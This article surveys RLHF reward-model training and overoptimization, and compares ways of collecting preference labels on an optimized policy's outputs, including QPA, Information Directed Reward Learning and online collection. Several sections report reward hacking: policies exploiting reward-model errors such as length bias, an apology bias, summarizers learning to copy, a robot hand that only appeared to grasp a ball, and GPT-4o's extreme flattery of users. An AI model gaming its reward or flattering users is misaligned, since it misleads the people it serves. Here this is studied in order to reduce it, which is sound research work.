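# Directing human preference labels to the outputs an optimized policy will produce

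## How reward models are trained, and why they fail on an optimized policy's outputs

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training AI systems, especially language models, toward qualities that people can recognize but cannot write down as a rule, such as the helpfulness of an answer or the faithfulness of a summary. People read two answers and say which is better, and RLHF turns many such judgments into a numerical score that a computer can optimize. Early applications were often control problems, including Atari games. The method became widely known through ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022.

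Human judgments are now one part of language model training among several. Lambert (2026), in the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three kinds of optimization that follow a model's initial training on large amounts of text. Instruction tuning teaches the model to answer questions by imitating examples. Preference training, which includes RLHF, shapes style and other qualities that are hard to quantify. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the subject of much of the newest work, improves the model on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Within preference training, developers have also shifted from human labels toward AI feedback, in which another language model does the judging. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a statistical survey also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treat AI feedback and verifiable rewards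 as extensions of the RLHF framework. Human labels still matter most where no program can check the answer and the question is what people want. They are also expensive. Lambert reports that in the years after ChatGPT appeared, open research groups could not afford data budgets of $100,000 to $1 million.

### The training loop

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) applied the loop to summaries of Reddit posts, starting from a language model they had already fine-tuned on human-written summaries. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible output a probability. Here, the outputs are the possible summaries of a given post.

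For each post, the researchers sampled summaries and showed two of them to a labeler, who chose the better one. They then used these comparisons to train a reward model, which is a language model with an extra final layer that outputs a single number. Training adjusts the model until the chosen summaries tend to score higher than the rejected ones. Finally, the policy wrote new summaries, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) changed the policy in small steps to make high-scoring summaries more probable. The researchers could then collect comparisons on the new policy's summaries and repeat the process.

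The reward model scores outputs in place of people because reinforcement learning needs a score for every output the policy tries. The team's published data set holds 64,832 comparisons and took labelers thousands of hours. Labelers preferred the largest policy's summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time, after a correction for length.

### From comparisons to scores

A comparison says which output is better and nothing about by how much. To get from there to scores, most reward models rely on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ are the scores of two outputs, the Bradley-Terry model gives the probability that a person prefers A as

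$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

In an example from Liu and colleagues, a user asks who the South African president is. One answer names Jacob Zuma. The user prefers the other, which names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a recent source. Suppose a reward model scores the Ramaphosa answer 2.5 and the Zuma answer 1.0. The formula converts the gap of 1.5 into a probability of $1/(1 + e^{-1.5})$, or about 82%, that the user prefers the Ramaphosa answer. A gap of zero gives 50% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Scores of 102.5 and 101.0 would also give 82%, since the formula uses only the gap.

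Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to make the labels people gave as probable as possible. For each comparison, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the person's choice. In the example, the loss is 0.20 if the person chose Ramaphosa and 1.70 if the person chose Zuma, so a surprising label moves the parameters much more than an expected one. The standard version assumes that all labelers share one underlying scale of quality, but Liu and colleagues point out that labelers differ in expertise, attention and values.

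### The objective and its penalty

A policy trained only to raise its score can drift a long way from sensible text. Developers therefore add a penalty for distance from the starting model. With $\pi$ for the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the starting model, $x$ for a prompt and $y$ for an output, the usual objective is

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta \, D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

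The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. It is zero when the two are identical, and it grows as the policy puts weight on outputs that the starting model would rarely produce. The number $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for this divergence. In practice, the training program subtracts $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ from the score of each output. With $\beta = 0.1$, an output that has become 100 times as probable as it was under the starting model loses 0.46 points.

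Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to discourage the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output and to keep its outputs similar to the text they had trained the reward model on. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations still used the penalty in 2026.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) optimizes the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the objective's exact solution, in which the best policy gives each output a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving for the score $r$ gives $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The constant cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, which uses only the difference between two outputs' scores. A developer can therefore replace each score with $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$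 and train the policy directly on the comparisons, with no sampling during training.

### On-policy and off-policy data

Preference data are on-policy when the labeled outputs were sampled from the current or a very recent version of the policy being trained, and off-policy when they came from anything else, such as an older version, another model or a person. Stiennon and colleagues used a mixture, with labelers comparing summaries from the current policy, the initial policy, several baseline models and the Reddit users who wrote the posts. The original form of DPO samples outputs once, from the starting model, and Rafailov and colleagues note that practitioners would rather reuse public data sets than gather new judgments.

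The label "on-policy" expires. A comparison between two outputs of today's policy becomes off-policy data once training has moved the policy somewhere else.

### Why optimization leads to overoptimization

In the exact solution to the objective with $\beta = 0.1$, a one-point score advantage multiplies an output's probability relative to another output's by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. An output that the starting model produced once in 10,000 attempts can become the usual one. Training pushes the policy toward the high-reward region, the outputs that the reward model scores highest, but labelers may have seen few of them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes this as a problem of extrapolation, because people judged outputs from a different distribution than the one the optimized policy defines.

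Extrapolation alone would produce scores that are too high and scores that are too low, but optimization makes the scores that are too high more common among the policy's outputs. The policy produces good outputs less often if the reward model scores them too low, which loses some quality, but it produces bad outputs more and more often if they are scored too high. Length is the standard example. Longer answers may be better among the outputs that people compared, so a reward model learns to score length highly, and the policy then writes answers far longer than any for which length indicated quality. Stiennon and colleagues measured a bias of this kind in summaries that a person had improved by shortening them. Other people preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, while a reward model with 6.7 billion parameters preferred it only 62.6% of the time. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model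 beyond Semantics* (2026) documents a reward model that gave high scores to outputs containing apologies.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates the process with a small numerical example. A starting model produces outputs A and B with probability 0.49 each and C with probability 0.02. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward model's score mixes acceptability with an irrelevant feature that is abundant in C, so the scores are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The reward model correctly ranks A above B, but it wrongly ranks the rare output, C, above both. Putting these numbers into the exact solution with a progressively weaker penalty gives the following results.

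| Penalty $\beta$ | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | Average score | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.552 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.594 | 0.82 |
| 0.03 | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.620 | 0.86 |
| 0.01 | 0.77 | 0.00 | 0.23 | 0.625 | 0.78 |
| 0.005 | 0.31 | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.634 | 0.55 |

The reward model's score rises from each row of the table to the next. Acceptability rises while the policy shifts from B to A, then falls as it shifts from A to C. This is called overoptimization, which means that the reward model's score keeps rising while quality as people judge it stalls or falls.

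The same curve appears when people judge the outputs of real policies. Stiennon and colleagues trained a range of policies against one reward model, with penalties from strong to weak, and asked labelers to compare the policies' summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries. Under heavier optimization, labelers preferred the summaries less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with human judgment. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that direct methods such as DPO can also overoptimize, even before they complete a single pass over the comparisons.

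Lambert distinguishes overoptimization from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized policy gets better at earning the reward model's score, even on new prompts, but the score no longer tracks what people want. Lambert's recent example is the April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o, after which the model flattered users to an extreme degree and affirmed one who claimed to be both "god" and a "prophet". Biased labels may also have contributed to that behavior. Lambert notes that overweighting supportive answers in the labels can reinforce flattery. More labels of the same kind will not improve a reward model that accurately reproduces their bias.

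### Experiments with a simulated labeler

Tracing such curves with human labelers is expensive, because each method needs many points, with many judgments per point. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which OpenAI had trained on human comparisons, and treated its scores as the truth. This model, known as a gold reward model, labeled 100,000 pairs of outputs by always choosing the one it scored higher. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. They then optimized a policy against each smaller model and used the gold model to measure the true quality of the outputs.

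They optimized with PPO and with best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged, draws n outputs for a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. True quality rose and then fell under both methods. For best-of-n it followed the curve $d(a - bd)$, which peaks at $d = a/(2b)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data. The researchers chose this formula from runs with n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted a run with n up to 60,000. Training the reward models on more comparisons raised true quality and reduced overoptimization, although models trained on fewer than about 2,000 hardly beat chance.

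Gao and colleagues also used this design to test the KL penalty. In their runs it worked like stopping early, keeping the policy closer to the starting model without improving true quality at any given distance. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) found that when the penalty alone was made large enough to eliminate overoptimization, quality fell substantially. These results are expected, since a penalty doesn't add the information that labels can about which distant outputs are good.

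Later researchers added noise to the simulated labeler's choices. Human annotators typically agree only 60% to 75% of the time, so Coste and colleagues reversed a quarter of the labels in some runs. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a simulated labeler with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. In their noisy version, the labeler chose at random with probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry formula, which changed about a third of the labels, mostly where the two responses had similar scores.

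Even so, the design treats the large model's outputs as the truth, so it cannot reveal a gap between the labels people give and what they want. Gao and colleagues name this as their main limitation and recall a robotic hand that, trained on human feedback, only appeared to grasp a ball. They add that reward models may resemble one another too closely for the results to carry over to people. If the simulated labeler and the small models share mistakes, the experiment will not count those mistakes as overoptimization. The design is weakest for unusual outputs, because the simulated labeler is itself a reward model fitted to a limited number of human judgments, and its scores for very odd text are extrapolations too. It also doesn't reproduce the effects of labelers getting tired, confused or upset by what they read. The design is therefore better for ranking methods of collecting labels than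 for predicting how many hours of human work a method will save.

The most recent results from the design give a reason to look for better methods. Aouad and colleagues found that the best attainable quality grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so a 500-fold increase, from 600 comparisons to 300,000, raises it by only about 40%. However, they assume that whoever picks the pairs knows nothing about which outputs are good, and they leave choosing pairs based on earlier labels to future work.

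Developers have three ways to direct labels toward the outputs that an optimized policy will produce. They can sample outputs from the policy as it trains and ask people to compare them. They can select from a large pool the comparisons that the reward model is most uncertain about. Or they can search for outputs that the reward model wrongly scores highly, and add people's judgments of those outputs to its training data.

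## Why a label's value depends on the policy being trained

Directing labels toward some outputs leaves fewer for the rest, so it can make a reward model less accurate on average across all outputs. This can still be worthwhile because the reward model needs to be accurate on the outputs of the policy that developers train with it, and its accuracy on those outputs can differ from its average accuracy.

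Suppose one kind of output, such as very long answers, makes up 1% of the starting policy's outputs and 50% of the optimized policy's. A developer buys 10,000 comparisons, each between two outputs that the starting policy produced independently. About one comparison will be between two outputs of that kind (0.01 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 1). If the optimized policy produces the outputs instead, about 2,500 comparisons will be between two such outputs.

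About another 198 of the starting policy's comparisons pair an output in the region with one outside it. These teach the reward model how the region as a whole ranks against everything else. The reward model has only one label from which to learn which outputs within the region are better than others, although half of the optimized policy's outputs will come from the region.

Suppose also that the reward model scores every output in the region 2 points too high and every other output correctly. Its average error is 0.01 × 2 = 0.02 before optimization and 0.5 × 2 = 1.0 after, although the reward model has not changed. Accuracy on held-out comparisons, the usual test of a reward model, may not reveal this problem. A reward model that misranked every pair with an output in the region would correctly rank about 98% of pairs from the starting policy, but only 25% of pairs from the optimized policy.

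The error can itself cause the shift, because optimization favors outputs that the reward model scores too highly.

### How errors in the reward model reach the policy

The example follows a general rule. With $r$ for the true quality of an output and $\hat r$ for the reward model's score, any policy $\pi$ satisfies

$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]\,\right| \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\,|\hat r - r|\,\big]$$

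The reward model's estimate of a policy's average quality is off by at most the model's average error on that policy's outputs. Errors on outputs the policy never produces don't affect the estimate.

*Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives a version of this argument for tasks that take many steps, such as making a simulated robot walk. In such tasks, an action's value includes later rewards, discounted by a factor $\gamma$ for each step into the future. If the reward model's average error on the situations and actions the policy encounters is at most $\epsilon$, and the learning algorithm adds an error of at most $\alpha$, then the average error in the estimated values is at most $\epsilon/(1-\gamma) + \alpha$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, as in the paper's experiments, the reward error can grow a hundredfold. The paper offers the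 bound as intuition, not as a tight estimate.

Both bounds concern the estimated value of one policy. They don't limit how far a trained policy falls short of the best one. If $\hat\pi$ is the policy with the highest average score and $\pi^*$ is the truly best policy, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[r] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\,|\hat r - r|\,\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\big[\,|\hat r - r|\,\big]$$

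The trained policy $\hat\pi$ scores at least as high under the reward model as the best policy $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ can only have a higher true reward if the reward model scores $\pi^*$ too low, $\hat\pi$ too high, or both. This still holds with a KL penalty, because the penalty doesn't depend on the reward model. Labels on the trained policy's outputs reduce the error under $\hat\pi$, but they reduce the error under $\pi^*$ only to the extent that the two policies produce similar outputs. The main objection to labeling only current behavior is based on this limitation.

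Language models show the same dependence on the policy. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained five reward models for one starting policy, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. A simulated labeler compared outputs of the starting policy for some prompts and outputs from UltraFeedback, a public data set of other models' answers, for the rest. The five reward models differed only in the proportions of these two kinds of comparison in their training data.

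| Share of prompts with the policy's own outputs | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on UltraFeedback outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| 25% | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 75% | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% |

A test on UltraFeedback would rank the reward model in the top row first and the one in the bottom row last, but a test on the policy's own outputs would rank the bottom one first and the top one last. When the researchers trained the policy, reward models that were accurate on UltraFeedback but not on the policy's outputs trained it poorly and tended to cause overoptimization.

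Razin and colleagues proved that training is slow when a reward model gives almost the same score to all the outputs a policy is likely to produce, even if it ranks them perfectly. The time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the variance of those scores. In their experiment, this variance rose from 0.31 to 0.63 between the top and bottom rows of the table, so the better training results may come as much from wider gaps between scores as from better rankings. The variance also depends on which outputs are likely, so a reward model that works well for one policy can work badly for another. The researchers tested four public reward models, and none was the best for every language model they tried.

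### Choosing labels that separate the best candidates

If errors matter only where they change the resulting policy, a developer could choose which labels to collect by how much each would help find a good policy. This idea predates RLHF for language models. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), the researchers asked people about the pairs of video clips on which several reward models disagreed most, and found that in some tasks this made the policy worse. They wrote that one would ideally choose pairs by the expected value of the information in each answer, but left that to future work.

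Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021), in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, developed a selection rule of this kind. They illustrate it with a robot that collects food for a person whose tastes it doesn't know. The robot can take only four steps, and walls block some routes. It can ask the person to rate a cherry, a pear, an apple or corn. A method that tries to learn all the ratings equally well asks about all four. Only two routes could be best, and both pass the cherry and miss the pear. Those two ratings can't affect the choice, so the robot needs to ask only about the apple and the corn.

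The general method keeps a probability distribution over possible reward functions and updates it after each answer from the labeler. It then chooses the next question in three steps.

The program first uses Thompson sampling to build a short list of candidate policies, $\Pi_c$. It draws a reward function at random from the distribution, trains a policy that is close to optimal for that function, and repeats this several times. Each policy on the list is therefore close to optimal under some reward function that is plausible given the answers so far.

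Next, it picks the two candidates whose difference in return is most uncertain, where the return of a policy is the total reward it is expected to collect. With $\hat G(\pi)$ for the current belief about a policy's return, $\mathcal{D}$ for the answers so far and $H$ for entropy, a measure of uncertainty, the rule is

$$\pi_1, \pi_2 \in \underset{\pi,\, \pi' \in \Pi_c}{\operatorname{argmax}} \; H\big(\hat G(\pi) - \hat G(\pi') \mid \mathcal{D}\big)$$

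Finally, it picks the query whose answer should reduce that uncertainty the most. With $\mathcal{Q}_c$ for the available queries, $\hat y$ for the answer the model expects, itself uncertain, and $I$ for information gain, which is the expected fall in entropy, the rule is

$$q^* \in \underset{q \in \mathcal{Q}_c}{\operatorname{argmax}} \; I\big(\hat G(\pi_1) - \hat G(\pi_2);\, (q, \hat y) \mid \mathcal{D}\big)$$

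Both formulas save labels by using the difference between two returns. A policy's return is the sum of the rewards of the situations it visits, weighted by how often it visits each one, so anything that both policies visit equally often cancels out, as the cherry does. The size of the difference also matters, because a rule that tried to identify the single best policy would use labels to tell apart policies that are almost equally good.

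The researchers tested the method with simulated answers in several settings. In small grid worlds, it found better policies from the same number of queries than rules that reduce uncertainty about rewards everywhere, even though its reward model usually had a larger average error over the whole grid. This is direct evidence that average accuracy is the wrong target.

The largest gains were on a task in which a simulated robot moves along a corridor of 13 cells and must stop at a goal. The simulated expert rated short clips of movement. After 20 ratings, the researchers measured regret, which is how much less reward the trained policy earned than a policy trained on the true reward.

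| Selection rule | Regret, swimming robot | Regret, four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| Random clips | 11.8 | 15 |
| Most information about rewards in general | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| Largest expected improvement on the best rating so far | 12.0 | 17.5 |
| Information Directed Reward Learning, candidates updated for each query | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| Information Directed Reward Learning, candidates chosen once | 7.6 | 12 |

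Rules that chose clips to learn about rewards in general did no better than random choice. Information Directed Reward Learning first asked about clips near the start of the corridor, then about clips farther along as the learned policy began to move. It lost more than half of its advantage when the first list of candidate policies was never updated, so much of the benefit came from following the policies as they changed. The setting suits the method, though, because the clips came from an exploration policy that covered the whole corridor, and the other rules could easily use their 20 ratings on irrelevant places.

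Gains were smaller elsewhere. In a driving simulator with a simple reward, the method barely beat the rule that seeks information about rewards in general. On eight standard simulated-robot tasks with neural-network reward models and 1,400 comparisons, it learned faster on average than random choice, with a clear lead in Hopper. It did worse than random choice in HalfCheetah, even though the researchers had tuned their settings on that task. The method also took about 80 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 20 for the simpler rules, because it had to train three candidate policies alongside the main one.

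### Query-policy misalignment

Researchers had designed elaborate rules for choosing informative comparisons, but these often barely beat random choice. Hu and colleagues attribute this to what they call query-policy misalignment, in which labelers judge behavior that the current policy no longer produces.

The researchers demonstrated this with an agent that moves across a flat square from (1, 1) to a goal at (10, 10), traveling at most one unit in each direction per step. The agent learned from only eight comparisons between pairs of five-step stretches, which a program answered according to distance from the goal. The researchers chose the comparisons at random, by disagreement among reward models, or from the agent's most recent movements, then plotted the chosen stretches against the places the current policy visited. Most stretches chosen at random or by disagreement fell outside that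 area. Choosing from recent movements kept the comparisons inside it, and the agent learned substantially better.

This happens because PEBBLE, the widely used algorithm in this test, keeps past movements in a replay buffer to learn from them repeatedly, and draws comparisons from the same buffer. Much of the buffer comes from earlier, weaker policies. Reward models disagree most where labels are few, including in situations the agent encountered early in training and has since learned to avoid. Selecting comparisons by disagreement doesn't separate these from situations the agent is about to reach. Labels for the avoided situations do improve the reward model, but not in a part that affects the next change to the policy.

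The remedy is to draw comparisons only from a small buffer of the most recent trajectories, each a complete record of one attempt at the task. The researchers kept the last 10 for most tasks. A very small buffer yields pairs that are too similar to be very informative, while a buffer of 50 brought no improvement in a task where a four-legged robot runs. Their full method, Query-Policy Alignment (QPA), also takes half of the policy's training experience from the recent buffer and cuts each labeled pair into 20 pairs of shorter stretches to get more out of each label.

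In the results below, a program with access to the true reward labeled the comparisons. SURF, a rival method, extends PEBBLE by treating the reward model's confident predictions as extra labels. Scores are averages over five runs, and the last column gives the score of a policy trained directly on the true reward.

| Task | Comparisons | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
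| Two-legged walker, walking | 60 | 205 | 544 | 672 | 949 |
| Two-legged walker, walking | 100 | 389 | 611 | 803 | 949 |
| Two-legged walker, walking | 150 | 571 | 830 | 862 | 949 |
| Cheetah, running | 100 | 521 | 462 | 653 | 812 |
| Four-legged robot, running | 1,000 | 410 | 431 | 496 | 660 |
| Humanoid, standing | 5,000 | 28 | 45 | 79 | 503 |
| Humanoid, standing | 10,000 | 385 | 333 | 467 | 503 |
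| Opening a door (% success) | 3,000 | 80 | 50 | 84 | 100 |

In the walking task, QPA did better with 60 comparisons than PEBBLE did with 150, so it needed at least 60% fewer to match PEBBLE. In the humanoid task, no method got far with 5,000 labels, so QPA still needed more. Results also varied a lot between runs. The standard deviation in the walking task was often above 100 points, and the difference between QPA and PEBBLE in the door-opening task was well within the variation between runs.

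QPA makes three changes at once, so its scores don't isolate the effect of choosing comparisons differently. To test that effect separately, Hu and colleagues changed only the source of PEBBLE's comparisons in three tasks. The chosen stretches became much more probable under the current policy, and performance improved considerably. In a small trial, two people judged 100 comparisons of the running cheetah, and QPA again learned faster than PEBBLE.

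Recency is only a rough sign of what a policy will do. *DUO* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses a direct measure instead. It adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that the current policy gives to each action in a stored trajectory, and favors trajectories whose total is above average. An old trajectory therefore remains eligible if the current policy could still produce it. The paper favors such trajectories because the policy gradient, the direction in which training changes the policy, is an average over what the current policy does, so more accurate rewards for other behavior don't improve the next training step.

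### Labels for a policy that does not exist yet

However, the next step is only part of the way to the final policy, which nobody knows when labelers start work. If labelers compare only a robot's attempts at crawling, the reward model may learn to rank crawls perfectly without learning that walking is better. *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF* (2024) makes the same point about fixed collections of labels. If the data cover only the behavior of poor policies, the reward model is not guaranteed to recognize good behavior when a better policy produces it. This is the error under $\pi^*$ in the bound on the trained policy's shortfall.

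Lindner and colleagues address the problem by guessing where training might end. Their candidates are policies that could turn out to be the best, and the current policy need not resemble any of them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites this work for the view that labels are wasteful where the current policy may never go. The method supports a narrower conclusion, that labels are wasteful where they can't help decide between plausible best policies. For example, a label on walking can be useful even while the robot still crawls, because it may help decide between those policies.

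This method depends on the quality of its candidate policies. The argument for it assumes that the candidates include an optimal policy, but the experiments used only three or five candidates. If the distribution over reward functions is overconfident, every candidate may share the same mistake, and none of the method's queries could then reveal it. The method also requires training each candidate, which would take far more compute for a large language model than for a simulated robot.

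Hu and colleagues' method, QPA, collects labels throughout training instead of trying to predict the final policy. Each batch only has to guide the policy to its next version, and the following batch covers what that version does. QPA relies on the learning algorithm to discover better behavior, and the algorithm deliberately keeps the agent's actions varied. Performance suffered when the researchers removed that feature. QPA also needs labelers who remain available. In some of the harder tasks, its progress stalled once the labels stopped.

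The QPA researchers tested whether some labels should go to exploration. In two variants of QPA, they drew 20% or 50% of the comparisons from the whole replay buffer and the rest from recent trajectories. Performance on the simulated walking and running tasks declined. They conclude that searching the whole buffer finds high-reward behavior only by chance and wastes labels that could have guided the current policy. However, a replay buffer mostly contains the past behavior of weaker policies. The result shows that old behavior is a poor place to look for better behavior, but not that labels on candidates for the final policy, as Lindner and colleagues use them, would be wasted.

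For language models, the KL penalty makes the objection less serious because it keeps the best policy within some distance of the starting model. In *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) measure how well a policy $\pi$ covers the best policy $\pi^*$ by averaging $\pi^*/\pi$ over the outputs of $\pi^*$. A value of 1 means the two policies are identical, and high values mean $\pi$ rarely produces what $\pi^*$ often produces. In the opening example, the starting policy's coverage value would be about 25 if the optimized policy were the best one and the two policies differed only in how often they entered the region. Huang and colleagues proved that, with a KL penalty, the coverage value has an upper limit that falls toward 1 as $\pi$ approaches the quality of $\pi^*$. Sampling from a good current policy therefore also helps to explore what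 the best policy would do.

The guarantee is weak in practice because the limit contains a factor of roughly $e^{2R/\beta}$, where $R$ is the highest possible reward. With $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is about 485 million. A policy would have to be almost perfect for the limit to rule out poor coverage.

A developer can also collect labels on outputs from a policy slightly ahead of the current one. Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025) show in *PILAF* that drawing both outputs of every comparison from the current policy is not ideal, even for improving that policy. A comparison has little effect on the Bradley-Terry loss once the gap in scores is large, so fitting the labels and improving the policy can move the parameters in different directions. Their method draws some pairs from the current policy. In the other pairs, one output comes from a version of the policy pushed further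 from the starting model, and the other from a version pulled back toward it. They trained an 8-billion-parameter language model in rounds of DPO, with new comparisons from a simulated labeler in each round. The method matched the performance of ordinary sampling with over 40% less labeling and computation.

Labels chosen for training one policy may be less useful for training the next. Lindner and colleagues warn that their method, designed to find a good policy for a single environment, may not be the best way to train a reward model that generalizes to others. A developer who plans to reuse labels for several models has a reason to collect them on a wider range of outputs.

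## Collecting new labels as the policy changes

A developer who collects labels in rounds needs to guess less about what the final policy will produce, because each round's labels cover the latest policy's outputs. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), production teams rarely run RLHF as a single pass and instead keep updating their preference data and reward models.

Training can move a policy far from its starting model. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong et al., 2024) cites training runs at Anthropic in which an output's probability under the trained policy was, on average, more than $e^{25}$ (about 72 billion) times its probability under the starting model. A data set sampled from the starting model would almost never contain such outputs.

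### One round of collection

At the start of each round, the developer samples two or more outputs from the latest policy for each prompt. Sometimes one output comes from the latest policy and the other from an earlier version. These mixed pairs matter because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores. Without them, the labels rank outputs within each version but never directly compare an old output with a new one.

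Labelers then compare the outputs. Dong and colleagues could not afford human labelers, so they trained a preference model on public data sets. In every round, they used its choices to label the new outputs and collected no new human judgments.

Next, the developer combines the new comparisons with the old ones and refits the reward model, usually from its original starting point. Finally, the developer trains the policy against the new reward model, either restarting from the original policy or continuing from the latest one. A developer who continues must also choose which policy the KL penalty measures distance from. In the procedure that *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) analyzes, every update uses the original policy as the reference. Measuring from the latest policy instead lets each round add to the total distance from the original.

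Data collected in rounds can still be off-policy. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes several rounds of human and AI labeling that draw pairs from an existing pool, prioritizing those that resemble the reward model's past errors.

### Continuous collection for summaries and stories

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues collected labels continuously while training their policy, a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Labelers picked the best of four outputs, which spread the effort of reading each prompt over more options.

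The researchers set a schedule for the number of labels, $l$, that they needed by each point in training. With $f$ for the fraction of the policy's 2 million training outputs already written, $N_0$ for the number of labels collected before training and $N$ for the final number, the schedule is

$$l = N_0 + (N - N_0)\,(2f - f^2)$$

If labelers fell behind the schedule, training paused. The formula schedules most labels early. Of the labels due after training starts, 44% fall in the first quarter of training and only 6% in the last, when the policy is furthest from its starting point.

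The researchers fitted the reward model before training and refitted it 19 times, at equal intervals in the number of labels. Each refit started from the original language model and made one pass through all the labels so far. To track progress, they also showed labelers two outputs of the starting model alongside two of the current policy. They added the labelers' answers to the training data, which linked the scores of early and late outputs.

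They compared this online procedure with an offline one that used the same number of labels, all on the starting model's outputs. Three labelers judged the outputs for each test prompt by majority vote.

| Task | Labels for each policy | Preferred the online policy |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Reddit posts (TL;DR) | 60,000 | 64% |
| Summaries of news articles | 60,000 | 65% |
| Continuing a story happily | 5,000 | 50% |
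| Continuing a story descriptively | 5,000 | 52% |

For the Reddit summaries, the paper's introduction gives 71%, but its results table gives 64%. Either figure favors online collection, but runs varied considerably, and the researchers could not afford to repeat the ones that used human labelers. In the results table, the Reddit policy trained with 60,000 online labels beat the one trained with 30,000 only 40% of the time. More labels should not make a policy worse, so chance differences between runs may be nearly as large as the advantage of online collection.

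Ziegler and colleagues suggest that online collection didn't help with the story tasks because those tasks need very little data. Policies trained with 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 labels performed about equally well. They also kept the story policies close to the starting model, at KL divergences of 10 and 6, which may have left little for new labels to correct.

The summarization policies also learned to copy, which the researchers had not wanted. The online policy trained with 60,000 labels copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. Labelers preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96% and 84% of the time, respectively. The researchers had told labelers to penalize inaccuracy but not copying, and suspect that some labelers checked mainly for copying because it was quick. New labels kept the reward model up to date with labelers'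 choices, but couldn't correct for differences between those choices and what the researchers wanted.

With continuous collection, the reward model had often already trained on some of a poor labeler's answers by the time the labeling company identified that person. A bug in data collection, reward modeling or policy training could also stop all three. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that batches were a better compromise. The developer collects labels for one batch, freezes the reward model while the policy trains, and then samples the next batch from the new policy.

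Some researchers have returned to much shorter intervals. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) describes an algorithm that alternates between updating the reward model and the policy, using batches of 64 prompts and a simulated labeler. The paper reports that the quality of earlier online algorithms collapsed after some number of batches.

### Weekly updates and high-scoring responses

Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic collected labels in batches for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Crowdworkers chatted with 52-billion-parameter language models and chose between two responses at each turn. A reward model trained on the helpfulness comparisons was well calibrated, meaning that the gap between two scores accurately predicted how often people would prefer the higher-scoring response.

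When the researchers tested the reward model only on pairs in which both responses scored above a threshold, its accuracy fell as they raised the threshold. They give three reasons: telling two sophisticated responses apart may require greater ability, the training data contain few very good responses, and two high-scoring responses tend to have similar scores, which makes them harder to rank. Labels on a better policy's outputs directly address only the shortage of very good responses.

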